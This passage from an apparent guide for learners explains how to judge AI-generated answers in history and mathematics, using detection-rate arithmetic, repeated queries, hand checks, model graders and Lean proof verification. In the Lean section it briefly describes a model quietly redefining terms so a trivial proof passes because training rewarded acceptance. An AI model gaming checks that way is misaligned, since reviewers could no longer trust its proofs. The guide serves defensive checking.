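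Stringham and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a different measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them its strengths and weaknesses, and asked again. After the lesson, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting the model's failures. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but it fell in four subjects. For high-school statistics it dropped from 50% to 31%, apparently because people applied what they had been taught to questions it did not fit.

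These results are encouraging but tentative. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and everyone took the lesson, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing the same questions twice. Lessons like this also go out of date. The researchers found that, on a set of school mathematics problems sorted by skill, GPT-3.5 failed at least one problem in three on five skills, while GPT-4o did so on only one. A learner who had memorised GPT-3.5's weak skills would have distrusted GPT-4o mostly on skills where it didn't fail that often.

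The participants also judged each question before seeing any answer, so they were predicting failures rather than detecting them. Prediction helps a learner decide how likely an answer is to be right, but it doesn't help them find a mistake in it.

### The lack of a comparable experiment in history

No published experiment appears to have put errors into AI-written history and counted how many of them learners noticed. The statistics results can't tell us the rate for history, where errors could plausibly be easier or harder to notice. Most people can follow a paragraph about July 1914 more easily than one about regression, and they can look up a date in seconds. But a mistake in a calculation sometimes produces an absurd number, while a wrong name in a paragraph of history may not conflict with anything else on the page.

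The closest study of AI-written history tested memory. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) first had 193 people read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a ChatGPT summary or in a text adapted from a blog post by experts. Those who read ChatGPT's summary answered more factual questions correctly. An experiment with about 1,900 people found the same advantage for AI summaries over Wikipedia articles, even when the AI summaries had a political slant.

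The researchers took steps to keep errors out of the texts in these experiments. In the first experiment, they gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers before it wrote its summary. That kept the facts the same in both texts, but it may also have given ChatGPT's readers an advantage by fitting their text to the test. If clear AI summaries are easier to remember, that helps when they are accurate, but readers might remember their mistakes just as well. These experiments did not test that.

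Older research did use historical errors, but in films. In *Using popular films to enhance classroom learning*, people studied accurate texts about historical topics and watched film clips on the same topics. Each film contradicted the text on one point. People told to watch for inaccuracies later repeated as much of the false information as the others. Even people who spotted an inaccuracy sometimes gave the false version when tested later. Feedback about the inaccuracies did help. A film is more vivid than a chatbot's answer, so the effect may be smaller with text. But these people had already studied the correct version, which most learners asking a chatbot have not.

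Some history teachers have had their students examine AI-written essays. The American Historical Association published one teacher's account of testing ChatGPT's essays live with an undergraduate class in spring 2023. A teacher could roughly estimate a detection rate by changing ten facts in an accurate AI-written essay, telling students that it may contain errors, and counting how many each student finds. The teacher should also count how many correct facts students mark as wrong, and correct the errors with the class afterwards.

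### How much a passed check is worth

A detection rate can be used to calculate how much more likely an answer is to be right once it passes a learner's check. Suppose a model gets 90% of a certain kind of question right, and a learner asks it 1,000 of them, getting 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If the learner's check catches 15% of the wrong answers, the other 85 pass. Assuming that all the right answers pass too, 985 answers pass, and 900 of these, or about 91.4%, are right.

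If a check passes 900 right answers and catches 99 of 100 wrong ones, 900 of the 901 answers that pass are right, or about 99.9%.

In general, if p is the share of answers that are right and d is the detection rate, the chance that an answer which passes is right is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

The top of the fraction is the share of answers that are right and pass the check. The bottom is that share plus the share of answers that are wrong but still pass. The table gives examples.

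| Right before the check | After passing a check with d = 15% | d = 50% | d = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.1% | 66.7% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 91.4% | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 99.1% | 99.5% | 99.99% |

An answer looking right to a learner adds little evidence that it is right. If reading an answer catches 15% of errors, as in the statistics experiment, then an answer with a 90% chance of being right has a 91.4% chance once it has passed that check, though the learner will probably feel much surer than that.

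Reading for sense is an unreliable way to catch errors, even when the evidence is on the page. *Validation of illustrated texts* reports three experiments in which readers often failed to notice inconsistencies in what they were reading, even under conditions meant to encourage attention. A learner usually has a harder time spotting errors in a chatbot's answer, because a false statement can be consistent with everything around it.

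The table also shows that a strong check can make up for a poor model. If a model is right half the time and its answer passes a check that catches 99% of errors, that answer is about as trustworthy as an unchecked one from a model that is right 99% of the time. Differentiating a proposed integral is one such check.

The value of p should be the model's accuracy on questions like the learner's own. A learner can estimate it by checking a sample of answers, but can't take it from a general test score.

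The formula assumes that right answers always pass, which is reasonable for differentiation but not for human judgement. The engineering students rejected 21% of right solutions. If they judged 1,000 answers at the same rates, and 900 of these were right, they would accept 711 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so an accepted answer would have a 98.9% chance of being right. But they would also reject 281 answers, of which 189, about two-thirds, would be right.

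These numbers are only an illustration, because the rates come from four questions and people might judge differently if they saw fewer wrong answers. Still, when an answer from a mostly reliable model seems wrong to a learner, it is usually best to check it another way before discarding it.

### Answers that contain many claims

An answer can also be partly wrong. An account of the July crisis, for example, might contain twenty separate claims. If each has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About one such account in three would contain at least one mistake, even though each claim alone deserves a good deal of trust.

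Errors often aren't independent. A model that confuses two archdukes may get five claims wrong and the rest right. The share of accounts free of mistakes could be as high as 98% if all the errors fell together in the same few accounts, or as low as 60% if no two fell in the same account. The 67% is a reasonable middle case when a learner doesn't know how the errors cluster.

The fact-check in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found a much worse rate. Of the 50 conversations, 12 had answers that made factual claims, and 9 of those 12 answers contained at least one error. The sample is very small, and the rate depends on how many claims each answer made. If each answer had made twenty independent claims, the models could have been right on 93% of claims and still produced this result.

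Weak checks help little with long answers. Suppose a learner reads through the twenty claims in a way that would catch 15% of errors, and finds nothing wrong. The chance that all twenty are right rises from 67% to about 71%. If the learner instead puts each claim through a check that catches 99% of errors, and all twenty pass, the chance is 99.6%. This requires twenty separate checks, so it makes sense to ask for shorter answers or to check only the claims that matter for the learner's purpose.

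The same arithmetic applies to a proof with twenty steps, but one mistake usually does more damage in a proof than in a historical account. The rest of a historical account may still be sound if the date of a telegram is wrong, whereas a proof with a wrong step does not establish its conclusion unless someone can repair that step.

### Asking the same model again

An easy way to check an answer is to ask the question again in a new conversation and see whether the answer changes. How well this works depends on whether the model's errors are random or repeated.

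Two hypothetical models are both right 80% of the time. The first has a random 20% chance of error each time it answers, so if a learner asks it the same question eleven times, the majority of its answers will be right about 99% of the time. The second always gets the same 80% of questions right, and for each of the others it repeats the same wrong answer every time. Asking it eleven times leaves its accuracy at 80%. Someone who sees eleven matching answers can't tell which kind of model produced them.

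Real models are a mixture of the two. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 each of about 75 textbook questions ten times and kept the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

| Subject | Errors when asked once | Errors after keeping the most common of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 25% | 0% |
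| Intermediate algebra | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 27% | 2% |
| Statistics | 29% | 13% |

In algebra, most of the errors were slips that did not recur often enough to win the vote, but in statistics nearly half of the errors remained after the vote. There were only 24 statistics questions, so the 13% is about three questions that ChatGPT 3.5 kept getting wrong.

Deutsch and Oca found the same mixture in a newer model. Before surveying the students, they gave GPT-5.1 twenty questions from a standard mechanics test 100 times each. It answered correctly in 1,525 of the 2,000 attempts. On two questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so repeating the question would not have exposed the error. Those two questions account for 200 of its 475 wrong answers.

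On a test of electricity and magnetism, GPT-5.1 got one question wrong in all 100 attempts, choosing the same wrong option 87 times. The model saw each question as a screenshot and could reply only with a letter, which may have made it less accurate than in an ordinary conversation. Stronger models have since replaced it and should make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may still not be random.

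The two wrong solutions in the student survey came from questions where GPT-5.1 had chosen the same wrong option in most attempts, so a learner who asked again would probably have got the same wrong answer. But the students knew enough physics that 36 of the 38 rejected one of these solutions and 34 rejected the other.

Comparing notes with a classmate can fail in the same way. In the Munich mock exam, GPT-4 used the wrong table when it explained one exercise, and it gave this mistaken feedback 34 times to a class of 70. Two students who received it would have found that their feedback matched, and might have taken this as a sign that it was correct.

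In history, asking a model the same question again should work best on obscure details that the model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when asked for the same person's birthday, so anyone who asked twice would have had good reason to doubt the answer. Asking again should work worst on popular myths, which appear often in a model's training text and which it will repeat reliably. The fact-checkers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* came across "zombie statistics", false figures that stay in circulation and that even reputable sources such as Encyclopaedia Britannica sometimes repeat. A learner who gets two conflicting answers knows that at least one is wrong, but matching answers rule out little more than a random slip.

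A learner can also ask a model to look for mistakes in an answer instead of producing a new one. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested this on research manuscripts containing 145 known errors. With an ordinary request for a review, two models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, caught 12.1% of the errors. When explicitly told to verify the content, they caught 22.2%. Neither model is among today's leading ones, which are likely to do better. With a detection rate of 22.2%, an answer with a 90% chance of being right before the review would have a 92% chance after passing it.

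## Checking a mathematical answer or proof without special software

Asking a model to look over an answer is a weak check, but much of mathematics has stronger ones that need only pencil, paper and perhaps a calculator. They range from checks that take a few seconds to solving the whole problem again.

### Substituting back and reversing the operation

Suppose a student asks for all the solutions of x³ = x, and a model answers x = 0 and x = 1. Putting each value back into the equation gives 0 = 0 and 1 = 1, so both are solutions. If the model had offered x = 2, the student would have got 8 on one side and 2 on the other.

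But the list leaves out x = −1, and substituting the other two values does not reveal the omission. A student who remembers that a cubic equation can have up to three solutions has a reason to look for another, and can check by factorising. Since x³ − x = x(x − 1)(x + 1), and a product is zero only when one of its factors is zero, the only solutions are 0, 1 and −1.

Reversing the operation is nearly as easy. If the model gives x·eˣ − eˣ as the integral of x·eˣ, the student can differentiate it. By the product rule, the derivative of x·eˣ is eˣ + x·eˣ, and subtracting eˣ, the derivative of the second term, leaves the original function, x·eˣ. The answer still lacks the constant "+ C", which the student can't detect by differentiating because every constant has derivative 0. The omission matters if the student needs the curve that has slope x·eˣ and passes through the point (0, 5). The model's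 formula gives −1 at x = 0, so the student has to add 6.

Many other school operations have a reverse. Multiplying checks a division, and expanding the brackets checks a factorisation. University students can check the inverse of a matrix by multiplying it by the original matrix, which should give the identity matrix.

### Small cases, estimates and numerical values

A learner can test a general formula on special cases whose answers they already know. A bucket with top radius R, bottom radius r and depth h has volume πh(R² + Rr + r²)/3. Suppose a model gives πh(R² + r²)/2 instead. If the two radii are equal, the bucket is a cylinder and the wrong formula still gives the correct volume, πR²h, so this case doesn't reveal the error. Shrinking the bottom to a point does reveal it, because the bucket becomes a cone with volume πR²h/3 and the wrong formula gives πR²h/2.

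Checking many cases does not prove a general claim, even if they all pass. The formula n² + n + 41 gives 41, 43, 47 and 53 for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, all prime, and it keeps giving primes up to n = 39, where its value is 1601. A student who tested those forty cases would find no exception, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

Testing one case chosen to break a claim can be more useful than testing forty in order. A student looking for a counterexample could have found one much sooner by trying n = 41. All three terms are then multiples of 41, so the total can't be prime.

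Polynomials are a useful exception. Two polynomials of degree 3 or less that agree at four different values of x must agree everywhere, because otherwise their difference would be a nonzero polynomial of degree 3 or less with four roots, which is impossible. A student can therefore prove that (x + 1)³ = x³ + 3x² + 3x + 1 by trying x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which give 1, 8, 27 and 64 on both sides.

Estimating the size of an answer takes a little more thought. For the area under x·eˣ between 0 and 1, the student can see that eˣ is at least 1, so the curve never falls below the line y = x and the area is at least 0.5. The curve also bends upwards, so it stays below the straight line joining its endpoints, and the area is less than e/2, or about 1.36. The true area is exactly 1. The estimate would rule out the 4.44 that results from a sign error in the integral (x·eˣ + eˣ), but it would not rule out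 a wrong answer of 0.9.

A numerical calculation narrows the range of plausible answers. Cutting the area into four strips and using the height at the middle of each gives an estimate of 0.988, and eight strips give 0.997, so 0.9 looks very unlikely.

Numerical checks even work on formulas that few people could prove. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, describe a set of research problems in number theory that they put to people working with AI in the summer of 2026. One of them was to prove that an endless fraction equals 6/(3 − π). It begins

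−42 + 396/(−1047 + 38,400/(−4340 + …)).

Anyone with a calculator can cut the fraction off at −4340 and get −42.37505, which is close to the claimed value of −42.37508. Including more of the fraction brings the two numbers closer, so the formula looks right. But agreement to any number of digits does not prove that two numbers are equal. For example, e raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number but is not one.

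### Solving the problem a second way

Two methods that share few steps are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer by accident. A student who has checked x·eˣ − eˣ by differentiating could also derive it from scratch using integration by parts. This takes more work than the other checks, and it may miss an error if both methods start from the same misreading of the question.

A student who wants the area between the curves y = x and y = x³ from −1 to 1 might integrate x − x³ and get 0, because the region to the left of zero counts as negative and cancels the region to the right. The area is really 1/2. Redoing the integral by another correct method would give 0 again, but a quick sketch of the curves shows that the area isn't zero.

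When learners who can't solve a problem themselves ask a model for a second method, that method is probably a less independent check than they expect. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares generated and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by the earlier results they cite. Generated proofs resembled one another almost twice as closely as they resembled the human proofs, and this held across different models. A textbook's method is therefore a better check than another generated one.

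### How well students judge a proof

A learner can test single steps of a proof with numbers, but someone has to read the whole argument to know whether it works. Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, asked eight undergraduates to read four short arguments by other students and judge whether each proved that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is a multiple of 3.

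Only one was a proof. It starts from the fact that a number which is not a multiple of 3 has the form 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. The squares of these are 3(3k² + 2k) + 1 and 3(3k² + 4k + 1) + 1. Both are one more than a multiple of 3, so if n is not a multiple of 3, neither is n².

One of the other three arguments went straight from "n × n is a multiple of 3" to "n is a multiple of 3", which is the step that needed proving. Another assumed the conclusion by starting with n = 3m, so it in effect proved the converse. The last was confused and had errors in almost every line.

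Each student read the four arguments twice, and the researchers recorded a judgement at the beginning and end of each reading.

| | Right | Wrong | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of first reading | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| End of first reading | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Start of second reading | 72% | 22% | 6% |
| End of second reading | 81% | 19% | 0% |

The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, asked and answered questions throughout but never said which arguments were valid. At the end the students could no longer answer "unsure". The students therefore reached 81% with a teacher keeping them thinking. A learner alone with a generated proof would probably score closer to the top row.

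These percentages include the valid proof, which all eight students eventually accepted. On the three flawed arguments, the students correctly rejected the argument in 10 of 24 judgments at first (42%) and in 18 at the end (75%). These rates are rough because they come from eight students at one university.

The students mostly checked one line at a time, which misses faults in the overall structure. They were most often wrong at first about the argument for the converse, which only two of the eight rejected. One student said she "liked it" and could "see it better than the rest". Only the two students who had proved the theorem themselves earlier in the interview recognised it as a proof of the converse.

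A learner can guard against this fault by writing down how a proof must begin and end before reading one. Here it should begin by assuming that n² is a multiple of 3 and end by concluding that n is a multiple of 3. An argument that begins with n = 3m starts in the wrong place, because n = 3m is the conclusion.

Hand checks also help with individual steps. The muddled argument used 3n + 1 to stand for any odd number, but putting in n = 1 gives 4, which is even. Several students told the interviewer that they would try an example when reading a proof, but few seem to have done so.

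It can also help to check whether the same argument would prove something false. If n² is a multiple of 4, n need not be a multiple of 4, as n = 2 shows. Yet the argument with the missing step seems just as convincing with every 3 changed to a 4, so it can't be valid. The correct proof fails after that change because the square of 4k + 2 is a multiple of 4.

### Reading generated proofs

Stylianides and Stylianides (2024), in *Important mathematical competences for students in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, argue that this kind of reading matters more now that a model can write the proof and the student has to judge it. Posing as an overeager student, they asked ChatGPT to prove Pythagoras' theorem by induction, a method that proves a claim for 1 and then shows that if it holds for one whole number, it holds for the next. ChatGPT produced a proof. When they questioned its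 first step, it replied that the reasoning was circular and gave another argument. They then asked about triangles whose sides have decimal lengths, and ChatGPT replied that these were no problem, although induction on whole numbers does not cover a length such as 2.5.

Current models are much less likely to make this mistake, but the example still shows that one good answer to a sceptical question doesn't make the next answer reliable.

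*Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?* (Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas, 2026) followed 220 students on a university algorithms course and found no sign that practice at judging generated work improved their exam results. For half the course, each student replaced one homework exercise in four with getting a solution from ChatGPT-4o and finding the faults in its method and proof. The two groups' midterm averages were 60.7 and 61.8 out of 101, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, students had only a small amount of this practice, and the researchers did not measure how many of the faults they found.

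One example from their handout shows how a small case can expose a flaw in a convincing argument. The task is to build a roller coaster from given pieces of track without going below ground. The generated method checks the height only where two pieces join. A piece that starts at ground level, goes down one step and then up one step passes this test, even though it runs underground in the middle. A student who tries a two-step piece can find the error without following the rest of the method.

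Experts find research-level proofs slow to judge and sometimes disagree about them. *IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) collected 77 research-level problems from mathematicians, who then marked AI models' answers from 0 to 3. The best model, GPT-5.4, completely solved an estimated 49% of the problems. As in the 2025 olympiad tests, the answers almost never indicated that the model was stuck. When other mathematicians re-marked some of the answers, they gave the same score in 56.2% of cases and came within one point in 89.6%.

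Experts had trouble marking First Proof, a mid-2026 test of AI on ten research problems in mathematics. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best model got "six or seven" of them basically right. The score is inexact because some proofs were on the border between a minor gap and a serious one, even after paid experts had spent two days together at Harvard marking them. According to Scientific American, checking a typical new proof takes half a year or more.

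### Asking a second model to grade the proof

A learner who can't judge a proof can paste it into another model and ask whether it is correct. The value of this check depends on how often the second model accepts flawed proofs.

Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) measured this in *QEDBENCH*, using 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate mathematics problems. Five models wrote proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them and passed 67.7%. Seven models then marked the same proofs. The table shows the results for three of these seven. The last column and two of the figures for rejected proofs are calculated from the published rates.

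| Model used as judge | Flawed proofs it accepted | Correct proofs it rejected | Chance that an accepted proof was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 9% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 12.3% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 2% | 73% |

A pass from GPT-5.2 Pro thus raised the chance that a proof was correct from about 68% to 83%. This improvement is useful, but about one in six accepted proofs was still flawed. For each problem, the judges also had a marking scheme that experts had refined, which a learner would not have.

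A judge's overall pass rate can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of the proofs, closer to the experts' 67.7% than any other judge, but largely because the correct proofs it rejected offset many of the flawed ones it accepted.

The judges Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max inflated marks most in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, where the proofs were weakest. Experts accepted only 27.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's proofs in combinatorics, compared with 100% in differential equations. Llama and Qwen also tended to give slightly higher marks to proofs with many formulas, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

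Newer models differ widely in how strictly they judge proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models only a problem and a proof, which is usually all a learner's second model would have. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the flawed proofs and accepted 78.9% of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the flawed ones. If half the proofs had been valid, a proof that GPT-5.5 accepted would have had a 75% chance of being correct, compared with 61% for one that Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. The proofs were chosen because they were hard to judge, so both models should do better on ordinary homework.

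GPT-5.5 was also sometimes right for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues required its explanation to match the experts', its score on flawed proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%. A learner should therefore ask the judge to name the first wrong step and then check that step, since one step is often much easier to judge than the whole proof.

Giving the judge a correct solution seems to help a great deal. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), a model given a reference solution agreed with former olympiad medallists on 48 of 50 proofs and was too strict on the other two. The problems and models differed from those in the other studies, so the reference solution may not explain the whole improvement. But a student whose textbook includes solutions can easily give the model one.

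Another way to make the check stricter is to accept a proof only if several judges all pass it. Grayzel (2026) tried this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using three cheap models, each given a correct proof and a marking scheme. Human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs that all three models accepted, the highest share for any voting rule tested.

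It may be wise to have a proof judged by an AI model from a different company than the one that wrote it. Henkel reports that judges in the Open Proof Corpus were least accurate on proofs by their own model. Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no favouritism of this kind in the marks judges gave, so the benefit is uncertain, but switching takes little effort.

### Grading the Ramanujan Challenge

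The Ramanujan Challenge tested whether preparation makes a model a better judge. Its eight main questions drew 137 distinct written proofs, most or all produced with AI. Some correct proofs came from people with no mathematical training, and one of these was simpler than the organisers' own. But the human reviewers judged only 54 proofs correct and 30 partial, and found major problems in the other 53.

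Sorani and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna sort the proofs into the same three grades. They then repeated the test with extra material. To produce this material, a program ran any code that came with the proof, and one AI agent listed the problems in the written argument. A second agent reviewed the code without seeing the argument, and a third looked for conflicts between the two reviews.

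| Written proofs | Without the extra material | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the human grade | 66.2% | 63.3% |
| Proofs wrongly graded correct, as a share of those the reviewers had not passed | about 12% | about 8% |
| Correct proofs given a lower grade | 28.4% | 35.8% |

The extra material made the models stricter but no more accurate overall. The stricter grading could still be useful to a learner who mainly fears accepting a bad proof. On these figures, a proof had a 39% chance of being correct before any grading. If the models graded it correct, that chance was 80% without the material and 84% with it. The material helped more with code, where agreement rose from 54.2% to 63.3%.

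The false acceptance rate of 12% is far lower than the 38% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and newer models probably account for some of the difference. The models in the Challenge could also call a doubtful proof "partial" instead of having to pass or fail it. The human grades are less certain than they look, since one person usually marked each part of a submission, with AI help.

### Which tasks a learner can check

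Not every learner can check an answer, even in a checkable subject like mathematics. The table sorts some common tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | Own check | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Factorise an expression | Expand the brackets | Whether it factorises further |
| Solve an equation | Substitute the answers | Missing solutions |
| Find an integral | Differentiate | A missing constant |
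| Find an eigenvector of a matrix | Multiply it by the matrix | Other eigenvectors |
| Count arrangements or find a probability | List every outcome in a smaller version | A pattern that breaks later |
| Turn a word problem into equations | Estimate the answer and check the units | Equations that describe a different situation |
| Prove a general statement | Read and test every step | Any gap the reader overlooks |

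Most school algebra and calculus is among the easiest mathematics for a student to check. So are many university calculations, including solving differential equations, where the student can substitute the proposed solution into the equation. Word problems are harder to check than they look, because substituting an answer into the model's equations doesn't show whether those equations fit the problem. School geometry proofs are among the hardest to check, along with most of what a mathematics degree teaches in analysis and abstract algebra. A claim that a general statement is false can be an exception, since a single counterexample settles it. For example, n² + n + 41 is not always prime, because n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

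A task's place in the table can depend on what the learner knows, since someone who hasn't learned calculus can't check an answer by differentiating. Checking is particularly hard for students on their first proof course, because they are still learning to tell a proof from a plausible argument. They are safer practising with a model on exercises that have a printed solution, unless they can have [the proof checked by a computer](#).

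## Having a mathematical proof checked by a computer

A student who can't judge a written proof can ask a model to rewrite it in a language that a computer can check. The programs that check these proofs are called proof assistants. The one mathematicians use most is Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013.

Until recently, people had to rewrite proofs by hand so that a computer could check them. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. The computer-checked version of that proof took about 20 person-years, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had written a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

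### How Lean checks a theorem

Here is a complete theorem in Lean, with its proof:

```
theorem one_plus_one : 1 + 1 = 2 := by rfl
```

The theorem is named `one_plus_one`. Its formal statement is between the colon and `:=`, and its proof comes after `:=`. The instruction `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", makes Lean work out both sides from their definitions and confirm that they are the same.

In Lean, every natural number is either 0 or the number after another natural number, so 1 is the number after 0, and 2 is the number after 1. Addition has two rules. Adding 0 to n gives n, and adding the number after m to n gives the number after n + m. The second rule makes 1 + 1 the number after 1 + 0. The first rule makes 1 + 0 equal to 1, so 1 + 1 is the number after 1, which is 2. If a student changes the theorem from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 1 = 3, Lean reports an error.

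Lean also requires proofs of facts that most people take for granted. The first rule gives n + 0 = n immediately, but neither rule gives 0 + n = n, so it needs a proof by induction. The Natural Number Game, a popular online introduction to Lean, consists of proving facts like this one.

Instructions like `rfl` are called tactics, and some of them run long automatic searches. A tactic can have bugs, but it must produce a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic rules of Lean's logic. If a tactic makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so users don't have to trust the tactics or whoever wrote the proof.

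Most proofs build on Mathlib, Lean's shared library. According to Hales, it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, from more than 700 contributors. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that it covers most undergraduate mathematics. Human experts review what goes into Mathlib, so a statement that uses only its definitions is easier to trust than one that depends on definitions a model has just written.

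AI companies now often release Lean code with their mathematical results. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, November 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, lists four questions to ask before believing that Lean has confirmed a theorem. The questions apply to a homework exercise as well as to a famous conjecture.

### Does the formal statement match the intended theorem?

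Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement the author had in mind. Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A careless version in Lean might be:

```
∀ n x y z : ℕ, n > 2 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers n, x, y and z, if n is greater than 2, then xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement because it is well formed. It would not accept a proof of it, so anyone who tried to prove this version would soon run into trouble.

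Mistakes that make a theorem too easy are more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof. For example, the twin prime conjecture says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Someone might write it as:

```
∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
```

This means that for every N there is a number p such that, *if* p is greater than N, then p and p + 2 are both prime. But p = 0 always works, because 0 is never greater than N and so the condition never applies. The statement is therefore true for a reason unrelated to primes. The arrow should have been an "and". A learner can catch both mistakes by hand by trying 0 and other extreme values in the formal statement and looking for a trivial way to make it true.

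Checking that a formal statement is right is much harder when it depends on long definitions outside Mathlib. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on over 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind its statement take up around 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against mistakes that make a theorem false, like the one in the Fermat example, but weaker evidence against mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

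Sometimes the code doesn't even attempt the main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which around 45% came with some Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Buzzard also reports that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that come with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. (The 45% refers to papers and the 290 to theorems, so neither figure can be worked out from the other.)

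One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls impressive but not the headline result. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who assumed that it did would have been wrong about roughly one in eight.

In a much smaller example, the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to its own 26 Lean files. *The Footprint Moved* reports that six different kernels accepted all 26 files, but that thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

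A written proof can also differ from the formal proof that comes with it. Suppose a model writes a proof in English with a mistake in the fifth step, then translates it into Lean. The translation of that step fails, so the model tries other approaches until it finds a valid one. Lean accepts the result and the theorem is true, but the English proof still contains the mistake.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof, which a computer can check, does not correspond to the written one. The paper also proves that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, though this result does not show how often translations go wrong.

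In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) regard the Lean check as good evidence that the theorem is correct, even though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But a student revising from a generated proof usually reads the English version, which they still have to check as carefully as if there were no Lean code.

### Does the code compile, and does it prove that statement?

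Compiling a Lean file means running it through Lean to see whether any errors come up. A student can do this in a web browser for a short proof. Anthropic's Fermat proof is 13 million lines long, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory compiling it, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Before compiling the code, he had put it in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because Lean code can run other commands as it compiles and could in theory delete files.

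A Lean proof can compile and still have gaps, because the keyword `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof. This is convenient when writing a long proof in pieces. The editor marks a proved theorem with two blue ticks, but the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that these ticks can appear even when the theorem relies on an earlier result that uses `sorry`.

A student can check a Lean proof for gaps by typing `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. Lean then lists everything the proof assumes without proving. A complete proof should show at most three standard assumptions, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. If `sorryAx` is on the list, part of the proof is missing.

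The code might also prove something other than what it appears to prove. Lean lets users write their own definitions and notation, so a file could define "prime" to mean "greater than 1". A theorem in that file could then look exactly like the twin prime conjecture and be trivial to prove. A model could do this by accident, or because its training rewarded whatever got a proof accepted. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. It recommends checking them with a tool called comparator, which works as follows:

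1. Someone the user trusts writes the formal statement in a separate file, without a proof.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data.
3. Outside the sandbox, a kernel checks the exported proof again.
4. Comparator confirms that the theorem proved is the one in the trusted file.

A teacher could write the trusted statement for an exercise once and give it to the whole class. Students would then need to worry much less about whether a model had changed the question.

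### Could a false proof get past the kernel?

The kernel is itself a program, and in 2026 people found bugs in it. The best-known case involved the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

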